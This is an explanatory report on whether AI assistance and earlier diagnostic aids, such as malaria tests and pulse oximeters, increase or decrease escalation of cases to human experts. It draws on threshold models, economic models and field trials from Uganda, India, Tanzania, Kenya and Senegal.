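# Does AI Assistance Increase or Decrease Escalation to Human Experts?

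## What counts as escalation, and when is there too much or too little of it?

Escalation means passing a case, or a question about it, to a person with more expertise or authority. Medicine usually calls it referral. Large services depend on it because experts are scarce and most cases do not need one. A village health worker, a family doctor or a call-centre agent sees the case first and passes it on if they cannot handle it. *Performance measures of the specialty referral process* (Guevara, Hsu and Forrest, 2011) notes that patients in developed countries reach specialists mainly through a referral from primary care.

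A frontline user is the person who sees a case first and decides whether to handle it or pass it to an expert. This includes patients deciding at home whether to see a doctor. Many frontline users now have AI to help them, which can lead them to escalate more cases by flagging risks or raising doubts, or fewer by solving the case or making them overconfident. Knowing whether escalation rose or fell is not enough to tell whether the right cases reached an expert.

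### Three cases

A mother in rural Uganda brings a feverish two-year-old to a community health worker, a neighbour with little or no medical background who has been trained to handle a few common diseases. A one-page chart from the World Health Organization (2019) sets out what the worker should do. A child with any danger sign should be referred urgently. If there is no danger sign, the worker should treat diarrhoea, malaria or fast breathing at home and check the child again in three days. The worker should also refer any problem they cannot manage. *Caregivers' compliance with referral advice* (Lal, Ndyomugenyi and colleagues, 2018) analysed two Ugandan trials in which the danger signs included convulsions, extreme weakness and a temperature of 38.5 °C or more. The "expert" was often a nurse at a small health centre, since an expert here only has to know more than the frontline user.

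In the second case, an angry customer writes to an online shop for the third time about a missing refund. The support agent can keep trying or bring in a supervisor, who may know no more about refunds but may have the authority to make an exception. Sometimes the first contact is an AI. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 11,069 chats on Alibaba's marketplace Taobao that an AI agent handled while a human worker supervised. A monitoring algorithm passed 44.1% of them to the worker because the request exceeded the AI's abilities, and 8.6% because the customer showed frustration or doubt. Workers took over another 12.3% on their own judgement, and the AI finished the remaining 35.0% alone. Deferral means that an AI system leaves a case to a person instead of answering it. The hand-off is the whole transfer, including the information that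 goes with the case and whether the person takes it up.

In the last example, a man wakes at night with a tight chest. He can call an ambulance, see a doctor in the morning or wait. He is the frontline user, and he may ask a chatbot what to do. His default action is what he would have done without the chatbot, and the chatbot's effect on escalation is any change it makes to that action. If he would have called an ambulance anyway, correct advice to call one has no effect on escalation.

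### Two kinds of mistake

Each decision can go wrong in two ways.

| | The case needed an expert | The case did not need an expert |
|---|---|---|
| **Escalated** | Correct escalation | Over-escalation |
| **Kept** | Under-escalation | Correctly kept |

Over-escalation is escalating a case that the frontline user could have handled just as well as the expert. Under-escalation is keeping a case that needed the expert. In emergency medicine, the terms are overtriage and undertriage, from triage, the sorting of patients by urgency.

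Over-escalation wastes several people's time. The Ugandan mother loses hours, because walking is often the main way to travel and some villages are more than seven kilometres from a health centre. The expert loses time too, and everyone else in the queue waits longer, including some who may be seriously ill. *Ear, Nose and Throat (ENT) disease diagnostic error in low-resource health care* judged 56.6% of 1,372 referrals to a specialist hospital clinic inappropriate; clinicians at lower-level hospitals could have treated two-thirds of those patients. A German study, *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents* (2025), notes that needless alarms are most burdensome outside normal working hours, when few staff are on duty.

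Under-escalation first harms the person with the problem. Surgery allows a rough comparison of over- and under-escalation, because hospitals must decide which patients go to intensive care after an operation. In *Association of Sociodemographic Factors With Overtriage, Undertriage, and Value of Care*, patients who received more intensive care than their risk called for had direct costs of about $16,200, compared with $14,100 for patients of similar risk. Among patients who received less than they needed, 1.5% died in hospital, compared with 0.7% of patients of similar risk. The groups may have differed in ways other than risk. The German study cites earlier work in which undertriaged trauma patients died more often than correctly triaged ones, but none of the few undertriaged patients in its own sample died.

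Most fields accept many needless escalations to avoid a few missed ones. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*, a systematic review, reports that earlier studies treat 50% overtriage and 5% undertriage as acceptable. This tolerance implies a low escalation threshold, which is the probability of serious trouble above which escalating is worthwhile.

### Why the escalation rate is not enough

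Take 1,000 cases, of which 50 need an expert, and two AI tools that each lead frontline users to escalate 100.

| Out of 1,000 cases | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 100 | 100 |
| Needed an expert and reached one | 45 | 20 |
| Needed an expert but stayed with the frontline user | 5 | 30 |
| Escalated without need | 55 | 80 |

Both tools escalate 100 cases, a rate of 10%, but of the fifty people who needed help, tool A misses five and tool B misses thirty. B does better than chance, since picking 100 cases at random would catch about five of the fifty. A is still clearly better, but you can't tell that from the escalation rates alone.

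A change in the escalation rate is just as hard to interpret, because the same drop can follow from a helpful tool or a harmful one. Suppose that the same frontline users, working without any tool, had escalated 150 cases and caught 40 of the 50 that needed an expert. Either tool then lowers the escalation rate from 15% to 10%, but five more people get the help they need with A, and twenty fewer with B.

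Something close to this happened in the Ugandan trials, which did not involve AI. In *Community health workers adherence to referral guidelines*, Lal, Ndyomugenyi and colleagues (2016) found that, in the villages with more malaria, health workers failed to refer 58.8% of the children with a temperature of 38.5 °C or more, which on its own called for urgent referral. Only 8.0% of the children had a fever that high, and the workers referred 15.2% of 18,497 child visits, but most referrals went to other children. Those referrals were not necessarily mistakes, since the guidelines listed many other reasons to refer, including a fever with a negative malaria test. Still, the workers under-escalated one of the most urgent groups despite a high overall referral rate.

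Health services nonetheless count referrals far more often than they assess whether they were appropriate. Guevara and colleagues collected 244 published measures of the specialist referral process. Of these, 42 measured referral rates, 13 measured appropriateness, and none measured safety. Referral rates are probably popular largely because they are easy to collect.

Counting the errors directly is better, but the result depends on the denominator. Of tool A's 100 escalations, 55 were needless, which gives an over-escalation rate of 55%. Dividing the same 55 by the 950 cases that did not need an expert gives 5.8%. *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol*, a study of a Norwegian trauma centre, used the first method because the hospital treated about 3,400 people with minor injuries a year. Few of them were plausible candidates for a trauma team, and including them would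 have made overtriage look tiny. The definition of need matters at least as much as the denominator. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit* (2026) applied two families of definitions to Swedish and Norwegian trauma registries and found undertriage of 16–20% under one and 39–58% under the other.

Someone also has to decide, usually afterwards, whether the case needed an expert, and this is often left to the expert. *Quality indicators for the referral process*, on mental health care in Norway, defines an appropriate referral as one that the receiving specialist considers appropriate, and notes that the referring doctor may disagree. They can disagree without either being at fault, because a specialist who finds nothing wrong knows something that the doctor did not know when the patient walked in. A more serious weakness for the study of AI is that the specialist sees only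 the cases that are referred, so this measure can detect over-escalation but not under-escalation. To find the patients whom a frontline user wrongly kept, researchers have to follow up cases that nobody referred.

### What a study may have counted

Several different events can occur between a tool's output and a patient seeing a specialist, and "escalation" in a paper's title can refer to any of them.

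- The tool's advice to escalate. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, varied the conditions and collected 960 answers. Among the true emergencies, the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of cases. That is a finding about advice. No patients took part, so it cannot show how many would have stayed at home.
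- The user's intention, such as a survey answer to "would you see a doctor about this?" People do not always do what they intend.
- A client's request for someone senior. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in its summary of a "first study" of generative AI and worker efficiency, reports that support agents' "escalation rate" fell by 25% once they had AI. The researchers behind that study had counted how often customers asked to speak to a manager, and had no data on actual escalations. An agent can refuse such a request, and can also consult a supervisor when no customer has asked.
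- The escalation made, when the frontline user refers the child or transfers the chat.
- The escalation completed, when the case reaches the expert.

The last two can differ greatly. Fewer than 10% of the children whom Ugandan health workers referred later appeared at a government health centre, according to Lal and colleagues' 2018 analysis. Even among those with severe signs in the villages with more malaria, the figure was 15.0%. If referred children with high fever there reached a health centre at that same rate, about six in every hundred children with high fever were both referred and reached one. The researchers matched paper forms at public facilities, so they would have missed families who went to private clinics, and the true number may be higher. *Adherence to the referral advice after introduction of rectal artesunate* reports a much smaller gap in a trial in the Democratic Republic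 of the Congo, where between 84% and 94% of caregivers followed the advice. An AI tool that doubled referrals would have very different effects in those two places.

An escalation can also reach the right person too late. On Taobao, when the algorithm handed over chats for technical reasons, customers were about as satisfied as those in comparable chats that a human had handled from the start. When it handed over chats because the customer was upset, ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale, and customers were 6 percentage points more likely to come back with the same problem. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to timing, since these transfers tended to come late in the conversation, and partly to workers then making less effort. Every one of those chats that needed a human would still count as a correct escalation in the two-by-two table.

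### Terms for how people use AI advice

Decision support is software that gives a frontline user a prediction, an alert or advice but leaves the decision to that user. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of this software as medical devices. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) similarly allows a tool for health professionals to inform or influence their judgement but not to replace or direct it. The AI agent on Taobao is not decision support, because it dealt with customers itself.

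A person or system is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated tool gives each of 100 patients a 20% chance of being seriously ill, about 20 of them will be. Calibration alone does not make a tool useful for escalation. If a tool gave each of the 1,000 cases described above the same 5% chance of needing an expert, it would be perfectly calibrated over the whole group but would not help anyone choose which cases to send.

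Overreliance is accepting AI output when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) pairs it with under-reliance, which is rejecting AI advice when it is right. The paper also separates reliance, a behaviour, from trust, an attitude. This matters in practice because someone may distrust a tool and still have to follow it, and a questionnaire about trust would not measure that.

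Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output without checking it, can cause too much or too little escalation, depending on which mistakes the software makes. The FDA's guidance divides the resulting errors into commission (following incorrect advice) and omission (failing to act because no prompt appeared). A health worker who refers a mildly ill child because of a false alarm over-escalates by commission, while one who sends a gravely ill child home because no alarm appeared under-escalates by omission. The FDA expects the bias to be strongest in urgent situations, when the user has too little time to consider anything else.

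## Why can the same assistance push escalation up in one place and down in another?

Whether a tool raises or lowers escalation depends largely on what people do by default. If a nurse already sends every patient with chest pain to hospital, a tool can't increase her referrals of those patients, only reduce them or leave them unchanged. The reverse is true for a nurse who sends none. The same software can therefore raise referrals in one clinic and cut them in another, even if it is equally accurate in both.

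### A threshold for escalating

Doctors often have to choose a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a sore throat that may be a streptococcal infection. An antibiotic helps if it is, and exposes the patient to side effects without benefit if it isn't. At some probability of infection, treating and not treating must be equally good. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how to find that probability by comparing the expected value of the two choices. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extended their method to diagnostic tests.

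The same calculation works for escalation. Let p be the probability that a case is serious, meaning that it needs an expert. Let B be the benefit of escalating a serious case instead of keeping it, and C the cost of escalating a case that is not serious. Escalating then has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. These are equal when

p = C / (C + B),

which is the escalation threshold. If C is 1 and B is 9, the threshold is 10%. Someone with these values would accept up to nine needless escalations to catch one serious case.

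Now suppose two clinics give their frontline staff an AI tool that flags some cases as serious. The tool flags 90% of serious cases (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 80% of other cases unflagged (its specificity). In the low-risk clinic, 4% of patients are seriously ill, compared with 20% in the high-risk clinic. Without the tool, staff at both clinics can't tell which patients are seriously ill.

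In the low-risk clinic, the default is to keep every patient, because the 4% chance of serious illness is below the escalation threshold. Of 1,000 patients, 40 are seriously ill. The tool flags 36 of them and 192 of the other 960. A flagged patient therefore has a 15.8% chance of being seriously ill (36 out of 228), which is high enough to escalate, so the escalation rate rises from 0 to 22.8%.

In the high-risk clinic, staff escalate everyone by default. The tool leaves 660 patients unflagged, and only 20 of them (3.0%) are seriously ill. The staff can now keep those 660, so the escalation rate falls from 100% to 34%.

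| Per 1,000 patients | Low-risk clinic (4%) | High-risk clinic (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk after a flag | 15.8% | 52.9% |
| Risk without a flag | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Escalations, before and after the tool | 0 → 228 | 1,000 → 340 |
| Needless escalations | 0 → 192 | 800 → 160 |
| Seriously ill patients kept | 40 → 4 | 0 → 20 |

Both clinics are better off. If we add 9 points for each serious case that reaches an expert and subtract 1 for each needless escalation, the low-risk clinic goes from 0 to 132 points and the high-risk clinic from 1,000 to 1,460. But the high-risk clinic now misses twenty patients it used to catch, so a study that counted only missed cases would make the tool look harmful there.

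*Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and a yes-or-no decision to act. A result therefore affects escalation only when it moves the risk across the threshold. A flag that raises the risk from 4% to 15.8% changes the decision, but one that raises it from 20% to 52.9% does not, because the staff would have escalated anyway.

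The tool should make no difference when a patient's initial risk is below about 2.4%, because even a flagged patient stays under the threshold, or above about 47%, because even an unflagged patient stays over it. The tool raises escalation between 2.4% and 10% and lowers it between 10% and 47%. The 1980 paper sets similar limits for medical tests. A doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only in between. Pauker and Kassirer's limits also account for the risks of the test itself, which narrow the range in which testing is worthwhile.

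Most services see patients at many levels of risk, so increases and decreases in escalation can cancel out. Suppose one clinic sees 750 patients at 4% risk and 250 at 20%, and the staff know which group each patient belongs to. Before the tool, they escalate the 250 and miss 30 seriously ill patients in the other group. With the tool, they escalate 171 people from the low-risk group and 85 from the high-risk group, 256 in all. The escalation rate rises from 25.0% to 25.6%, which most studies would report as no effect, but the number of seriously ill patients they miss falls from 30 to 8.

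Clinicians rarely do this arithmetic, and *How do physicians decide to treat* notes that they often weigh benefits and harms intuitively. *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* therefore used the threshold model to explain how health professionals decide on referral, rather than to prescribe how they should. It also extended the model to cover the whole diagnostic process, because the length of that process varies so much between patients in primary care. The benefit of acting may also depend on the probability of disease, a case that *The threshold model revisited* treats separately. For instance, a patient with dramatic symptoms may be both more likely to be ill and more likely to gain from fast treatment. Even with these complications, you can guess which way a tool will push escalation mainly from what the staff do with a typical case now.

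### Assistance that moves the threshold

So far the AI has only supplied information about patients. It can also change B and C.

If an AI system writes the referral letter and books the appointment, a needless escalation becomes less of a burden, even if the system tells the staff nothing about who is ill. If C drops from 1 to 0.25 as a result, the threshold falls to 2.7%, and the low-risk clinic should escalate everyone. If the AI instead helps frontline users treat serious cases almost as well as an expert, B shrinks, because it measures only what the expert can add. With B at 3 and C back at 1, the threshold rises to 25%, and the high-risk clinic should escalate no one. If a tool rules out the treatment that the frontline user would have given, as rapid malaria tests did for health workers who had treated most fevers as malaria, the expert has more to add and the threshold falls.

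A single AI assistant may do several of these things at once. A chatbot that suggests a diagnosis, explains how to treat it and offers to draft a referral gives information, raises the user's competence and makes escalation easier. Overall, it could raise or lower the escalation rate, and its accuracy alone probably isn't enough to predict which.

### What happens when users misjudge the tool

The calculations above assume that users know how accurate the tool is. If the same tool is used in a clinic where half the patients are seriously ill, an unflagged patient has an 11.1% risk of serious illness (50 out of 450), so everyone should still see an expert. A user who believes that the sensitivity is 99% instead of 90% calculates a risk of 1.2% and does not refer the unflagged patients. Escalation falls from 100% to 55%, and 50 seriously ill people per 1,000 patients do not reach an expert.

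How much harm this mistake does depends on the stakes. With B at 9, the loss is 50 × 9 = 450 and the saving from avoiding needless escalations is 400, so the net loss is only 50. It is this small because 11.1% is just above the 10% threshold. If B were 49, the threshold would be 2% and the user would make the same decision, but the loss would be 2,450 against the same saving of 400.

Too much trust can also cause over-escalation. Where only 1% of patients are seriously ill, a flagged patient has a 4.3% risk of serious illness, and the frontline user should keep the case. A user who believes that the specificity is 95%, when it is actually 80%, calculates a risk of 15.4% and escalates. This sends 207 of every 1,000 patients to the expert, only 9 of whom are seriously ill. By the user's own values, the harm from the 198 needless escalations is more than twice the benefit to those nine patients.

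Users can also trust a tool too little. If the staff of the low-risk clinic think that the specificity is only 60%, they estimate a flagged patient's risk at 8.6% and ignore the flag. Escalation stays at zero, and all 36 of the seriously ill patients whom the tool flagged stay with the frontline user. The cause is the staff's low trust in the tool, but someone looking at the referral figures might conclude that the tool was useless.

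### Cheap answers and cheap questions

Economists have reached similar conclusions by asking how organisations should divide knowledge between people. In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, Garicano (2000) starts from the difficulty of matching a problem with someone who can solve it. A support agent, for example, often cannot tell who knows the answer to a customer's question until somebody has tried to answer it. It therefore makes sense for frontline workers to learn the common or easy problems and pass the rest to specialised problem solvers. Economists call this arrangement a knowledge hierarchy.

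Escalation falls when frontline workers need less time to learn how to solve problems, and rises when supervisors need less time to help them. Suppose a support agent needs ten hours to learn to handle a certain kind of problem, a supervisor needs half an hour each time the agent asks about it, and an hour of either person's time costs the same. Learning is worthwhile if the problem comes up more than 20 times. Better training material that cuts the learning time to five hours lowers that threshold to 10, so the agent learns more and asks less. A chat system that cuts the supervisor's time to a quarter of an hour raises the threshold to 40, so the agent learns less and asks more.

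Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, illustrate this with nurses and ambassadors. With easier access to information, a nurse can now diagnose many complaints that used to require a doctor. An ambassador a century ago could decide matters as serious as war and peace because consulting the government at home took too long, but ambassadors had to consult it once communication became faster.

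To test the theory, the researchers used a 2006 survey of plant managers at about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries, and matched the answers to records of each firm's software. They treated two kinds of software as making knowledge easier to acquire. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) gives managers up-to-date information such as orders, stocks and machine failures, and computer-assisted design and manufacturing helps production workers solve problems on the factory floor. They treated intranets, the private networks that connect a firm's sites, as making communication easier.

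The results for plant managers fit the theory well. Those in firms with ERP had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy from head office over investment, hiring, new products and marketing, and those in firms with an intranet had about 0.19 less. The opposite signs help to rule out other explanations, because both technologies should have increased autonomy if they mainly helped parts of a firm to coordinate, and reduced it if they mainly helped head office to monitor its managers. Firms may have bought ERP because their managers were already independent, so the researchers also used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP vendor, has its headquarters. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP, and their plant managers had somewhat more autonomy, which suggests that at least part of the effect was causal.

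The evidence is weaker for production workers, whose position most resembles that of a frontline user. They had more autonomy in firms with design and manufacturing software, as the theory predicts. They had less autonomy in firms with intranets, but the difference was not statistically significant. The survey also measured who had the power to decide, not how often anyone asked for help. It supports the idea that different technologies push decisions in opposite directions, but it doesn't show how strongly AI will do so.

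### AI inside the hierarchy

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to a hierarchy of this kind. In the model, every problem has a difficulty between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and a person with knowledge 0.3 can solve any problem up to difficulty 0.3. In one version, the AI is only a "co-pilot" that answers workers' questions but cannot do their work.

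Suppose the AI's knowledge is 0.5. A novice with knowledge 0.1 gets stuck on 90% of problems, and the AI can solve 44% of those. A more experienced worker with knowledge 0.45 gets stuck on 55%, and the AI can solve only 9% of those. In the model, workers can ask for help only once per problem, so the novice asks the AI, while the experienced worker does better by going straight to a human expert.

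Ide and Talamàs argue that limiting workers to a single request has a similar effect to making them spend their own time on asking. If asking the AI took no time and workers could still go to a human afterwards, everyone who knew less than the AI would ask it first. Both of the workers above would then bring 50% of their problems to a human expert, down from 90% for the novice and 55% for the experienced worker. So the model predicts that an AI co-pilot will reduce questions to human experts mostly among novices.

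The prediction is different for autonomous AI, which does routine work itself. If the AI is about as knowledgeable as an ordinary worker, the best human experts switch to problems the AI cannot solve. The remaining workers still ask for help, but from people who know less. Ide and Talamàs cite what they call anecdotal evidence of this from investment banking, where field research found junior analysts becoming separated from senior partners as AI took over some of their tasks. If this evidence is right, counting escalations would miss the change, because the number of questions can stay the same while the quality of the answers drops.

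Ide and Talamàs's later paper, *The Turing Valley* (2024), looks at which problems reach the human. In its model, an AI tries each problem first and refers its failures to a person. People and AI are good at different things, so the person cannot solve everything the AI refers. Suppose the AI solves 60 of 100 problems, and the person solves 20 of the 40 it refers, or 50%. A better AI then solves ten of those 40 by itself. If the person would have failed at seven of the ten, the person now solves 17 of the remaining 30 referrals, or 57%. If the person would have failed at only three, the person now solves 13 of the 30, or 43%. Referrals fall from 40% to 30% in both cases, but the expert's time becomes more productive in the first and less productive in the second.

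These models have a serious gap for medicine because they assume that people who cannot solve a problem find this out when they try, and then ask for help. That roughly describes a programmer whose code won't run, but a family doctor who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion may not learn of the mistake until much later, if ever. In knowledge hierarchy models, workers may ask too rarely because asking is expensive, but never because they wrongly believe they have solved the problem. An AI system that gives plausible wrong answers makes that mistake easier to make.

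### When the AI and the user rely on the same evidence

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a model in which people can use AI badly. They split the benefit of AI assistance into two parts:

benefit of assistance = value of the information that the AI adds − penalty for using it badly.

The value of the information depends on what the user already knows. A tool that is excellent on its own may add almost nothing for an expert who has looked at the same X-ray. The penalty is the gap between the user's actual estimate and the best estimate anyone could make from the same information. For common measures of error, such as squared error, the effect of assistance is exactly the value of the information minus the penalty. Assistance does harm whenever the penalty is larger than the value.

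An AI can rightly increase escalation even if its flags would never justify escalating a case on their own. In one of the paper's examples, a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of those who have it and falsely flag 1% of those who do not. Based on one flag alone, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, it is 83.1%. With an escalation threshold of 10%, the patient should therefore be escalated when both flags are considered together, though neither would be enough by itself.

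But suppose the AI examines the same scan as the doctor and is misled by the same harmless shadow. Its flag adds nothing, and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will still put it at 83.1%, and will escalate about fourteen healthy people for every sick one. Amin and colleagues use the term correlation neglect for this mistake of treating two sources as independent when both draw on the same evidence.

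The mistake can also cause under-escalation. In the clinic where half the patients are seriously ill, imagine that the frontline user's own examination is as accurate as the tool. If the user finds nothing, the risk is 11.1%, still just high enough to escalate. If the tool then finds nothing either, and its errors are independent of the user's, the risk falls to 1.5% and the user can safely keep the case. If the tool has only processed the user's own notes, the risk is still 11.1%, but the user may well feel reassured. This seems a likely problem for chatbots, since much of their information about a case comes from what the user types in.

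Amin and colleagues define overlap as the share of the AI's information that the user already has, and use it to work out when correlation neglect does more harm than good. If the overlap is below one half, AI assistance always improves the user's estimate, however weak the AI. Above one half, a weak AI makes the estimate worse, and only a sufficiently strong one improves it. The harm from a weak AI can be small. In one of the paper's illustrations, the overlap is 0.67 and the user's own information is worth as much as their prior knowledge. The formula implies that even the most harmful level of AI accuracy then increases the expected squared error by only about 2%. With an overlap of 0.85, the maximum is about 7%. Other kinds of misuse, such as doing whatever the AI suggests, could do much more damage.

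Even a small average error in risk estimates can affect escalation a lot if it moves estimates across the threshold. With a threshold of 10%, a user who estimates a 40% risk as 80% escalates the case either way, but one who estimates an 11% risk as 9% keeps a case that should have gone to an expert.

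## What happened to referrals when simpler diagnostic tools reached frontline workers?

Long before language models, health services gave frontline staff simple diagnostic aids, such as a blood test for malaria, a clip that measures blood oxygen, and software that works through a fixed set of questions. Researchers tested several of these aids in large trials that counted referrals, and some trials also checked whether the patients reached a hospital.

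### Malaria tests in Uganda

The largest increase in referrals came in the two Ugandan trials, which gave community health workers rapid tests for malaria. One trial ran where malaria was common and the other in a highland area where it was rare. In January 2010 the researchers trained 381 workers, about three to a village, in workshops of three or four days. Each trial split its villages at random into two halves. In one half, workers diagnosed malaria by symptoms and gave an artemisinin-based drug, the standard treatment, to any child whose fever had no other obvious cause. In the other half, workers tested the child first and gave the drug only if the test was positive.

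*Referral Patterns of Community Health Workers Diagnosing and Treating Malaria* (Lal, Ndyomugenyi and colleagues, 2016) counted how many child visits over 19 months ended in a referral.

| | Malaria common | Malaria rare |
|---|---|---|
| Without the test | 109 of 10,599 (1.0%) | 314 of 2,404 (13.1%) |
| With the test | 2,651 of 7,501 (35.3%) | 782 of 1,097 (71.3%) |
| Negative result | 2,558 of 4,147 (61.7%) | 770 of 1,064 (72.4%) |
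| Positive result | 93 of 3,355 (2.8%) | 13 of 34 (38.2%) |

(The paper's text swaps the two visit totals for the first setting. Its tables give them as above, and only those totals fit the percentages.)

Almost all the children referred in the test villages had tested negative. This also explains most of the difference in referral rates between the two settings, because 55% of tests were negative where malaria was common, compared with 97% where it was rare. If 97% had been negative where malaria was common too, and workers there had responded to each result as they did, they would have referred about 60% of the children instead of 35%.

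The percentages overstate how many more children were referred, because workers with tests saw fewer children. Where malaria was rare, workers with tests referred children at more than five times the rate of workers without them, but made only two and a half times as many referrals. Perhaps some parents stopped coming once a visit no longer guaranteed medicine. The increase is large by either measure. Lal and colleagues cite an earlier Tanzanian trial in which health workers with tests were more than four times as likely to refer patients.

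### Why a negative test led to referral

Lal and colleagues had expected similar referral rates with and without the test, because all the workers had learned to refer children based on signs and symptoms. They attribute the higher rate with the test mainly to treatment. Workers without the test nearly always gave the drug, and may then have considered the child treated. After a negative result, workers had no drug to give and no explanation for the fever, which the researchers suggest made them look for other illnesses. Having no drug to give also made them more willing to refer.

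The training probably contributed as well. The workers' list of reasons for a non-urgent referral, which Lal and colleagues reproduce in their paper on caregivers' compliance, included a temperature of 37 °C or more with a negative malaria test. Only workers who had tests could apply that rule. The average temperature of the children they saw was about 37.4 °C where malaria was common, so a negative test would often have been enough to meet the rule. This was also the most common non-urgent reason on the referral forms, although the researchers recovered forms for fewer than one in ten referrals in that setting. The trials measured the combined effect of a test and an instruction about what to do when it was negative, so we can't tell from them how many of these children workers would have referred without the instruction.

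Read alone, the paper's adjusted results might suggest that the test had very little effect on referrals. An odds ratio compares the odds of referral in two groups, and a value of 1 means no difference. Where malaria was common, the unadjusted odds ratio for having the test was 61.9. It fell to 2.07 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 4.41) after the researchers adjusted for whether the worker had prescribed the malaria drug and for other factors. The adjusted odds ratio in the other setting was also 2.07, and neither was statistically significant.

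This happened because prescribing is a step between the test and the referral. The test changed who received the drug, and workers referred 0.6% of the children who received it but 61.8% of those who didn't. Comparing only children with the same prescription leaves out every referral that occurred because the test had changed the prescription. That comparison estimates only the test's effect by other routes, and the estimate is unreliable because workers without tests withheld the drug so rarely that the few children they left untreated were probably unusual. The unadjusted comparison is the right one for finding out whether handing out tests raises referral.

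### Were the extra referrals the right ones?

No doctor re-examined the children, so the trials can't settle whether workers referred the right ones. But a fever of 38.5 °C called for urgent referral whatever the test result, and by this measure the test reduced under-escalation a lot. In their paper on referral guidelines, Lal and colleagues found that, where malaria was common, workers referred 50.1% of the tested children with a fever that high, compared with 18.0% of the untested ones. Where malaria was rare, they referred 88.5% of the tested children and 44.1% of the untested ones.

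Testing may also have increased over-escalation where malaria was common. Children with a high fever made up about 45% of the referrals that workers there made without a test (73 of 164), but only 20% of those they made with one (530 of 2,651). Where malaria was rare, the share barely changed, from 23% without a test to 26% with one. Not all referrals of children without a high fever were needless, but Lal and colleagues think it impractical to refer every child with a negative test regardless of other signs.

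More worryingly, workers rarely referred children with a high fever who tested positive. Where malaria was common, they referred 8.2% of these children, compared with 75.6% of those with a high fever and a negative test. The rate for untested children was 18.0%. Of the 528 tested children with a high fever whom workers failed to refer, 368 had tested positive. These children had confirmed malaria and a sign that it might be severe, so the guidelines called for a dose of rectal artesunate (an emergency malaria drug) and an urgent trip to a health centre. Most received ordinary malaria treatment and went home. Most likely, having a positive result and a drug to treat malaria made workers think they had dealt with the case. The records don't show whether workers overlooked the high fever or saw it and judged that treatment would be enough.

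Few of the referred children turned up at a government health centre, but the test increased the number who did. Where malaria was common, Lal and colleagues traced 256 tested children and 7 untested children to a centre. Where malaria was rare, they traced 78 and 34. In the area where malaria was common, workers gave emergency rectal artesunate to 63 of the children they referred, but the researchers could trace only three of them to a government centre.

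### Oxygen readings in four countries

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger or toe and measures the oxygen in the blood. Low oxygen is a strong predictor of death in sick children, and clinicians often miss it when they rely on visible signs. The Tools for Integrated Management of Childhood Illness project (TIMCI) gave oximeters to primary care clinics in India, Tanzania, Kenya and Senegal. Some clinics also received a tablet with a decision algorithm that guided staff step by step through examining and treating a child.

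*Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms* (Beynon, Mhalu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of these tools in 172 facilities in India and Tanzania, with 157,677 sick children under five. Staff were to refer a child urgently if the child's blood oxygen reading was below 90%. Urgent referrals were two to four times as common in the clinics with the tools but remained rare. Control clinics referred 0.9% of infants under two months and 0.2% of older children.

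The oximeter could not have raised referral as much as the malaria test did, because so few readings were low enough to warrant it. Clinics recorded a reading below 90% for only 0.3% of the older children. Even if staff had referred all of them, the overall referral rate would have risen by at most 0.3 percentage points. In Uganda, at least half of all malaria tests gave the result that prompted referral.

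Most children with a low reading were not referred. The table covers those aged 2 to 59 months and includes the second TIMCI study, which Langet, Faye and colleagues (2025) carried out in Kenya and Senegal. The cut-off for a low reading in Senegal was 92%.

| | Low reading | Urgently referred | Attended after referral | Admitted after referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, oximeter | 79 | 14 | 6 | 1 |
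| Tanzania, oximeter | 91 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| Tanzania, oximeter and algorithm | 93 | 46 | 9 | 8 |
| Kenya, oximeter and algorithm | 203 | 26 | 6 | 5 |
| Senegal, oximeter and algorithm | 43 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Of 509 children with dangerously low oxygen, staff referred 104, and the researchers confirmed that 17 of those were admitted to hospital within a week. The true number admitted is probably a little higher, because the researchers lost touch with some families, including those of both children referred in Senegal. In India and Tanzania, they found hospital records of oxygen treatment for only one of the referred children.

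The two Tanzanian rows are the most informative. Staff in both groups had the same oximeter and the same advice to refer children with oxygen saturation below 90%. They referred 18% of these children when they had the oximeter alone and 49% when they also had the algorithm. The numbers are small, but a prompt during the consultation seems to have changed how staff acted on a reading they already had.

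Neither of the trial's two main outcomes improved. The first was admission to hospital within 24 hours of a referral. Among the older children, this happened to 12 in the control clinics, 22 in those with oximeters and 32 in those with both tools, out of tens of thousands in each group. The differences were not statistically significant. The second outcome was a "severe complication", which meant death, a delayed admission or an admission without a referral. These complications, most of which were admissions rather than deaths, were slightly more common among older children in the oximeter clinics than in the control clinics (143 cases compared with 77), an increase of about one child in a thousand.

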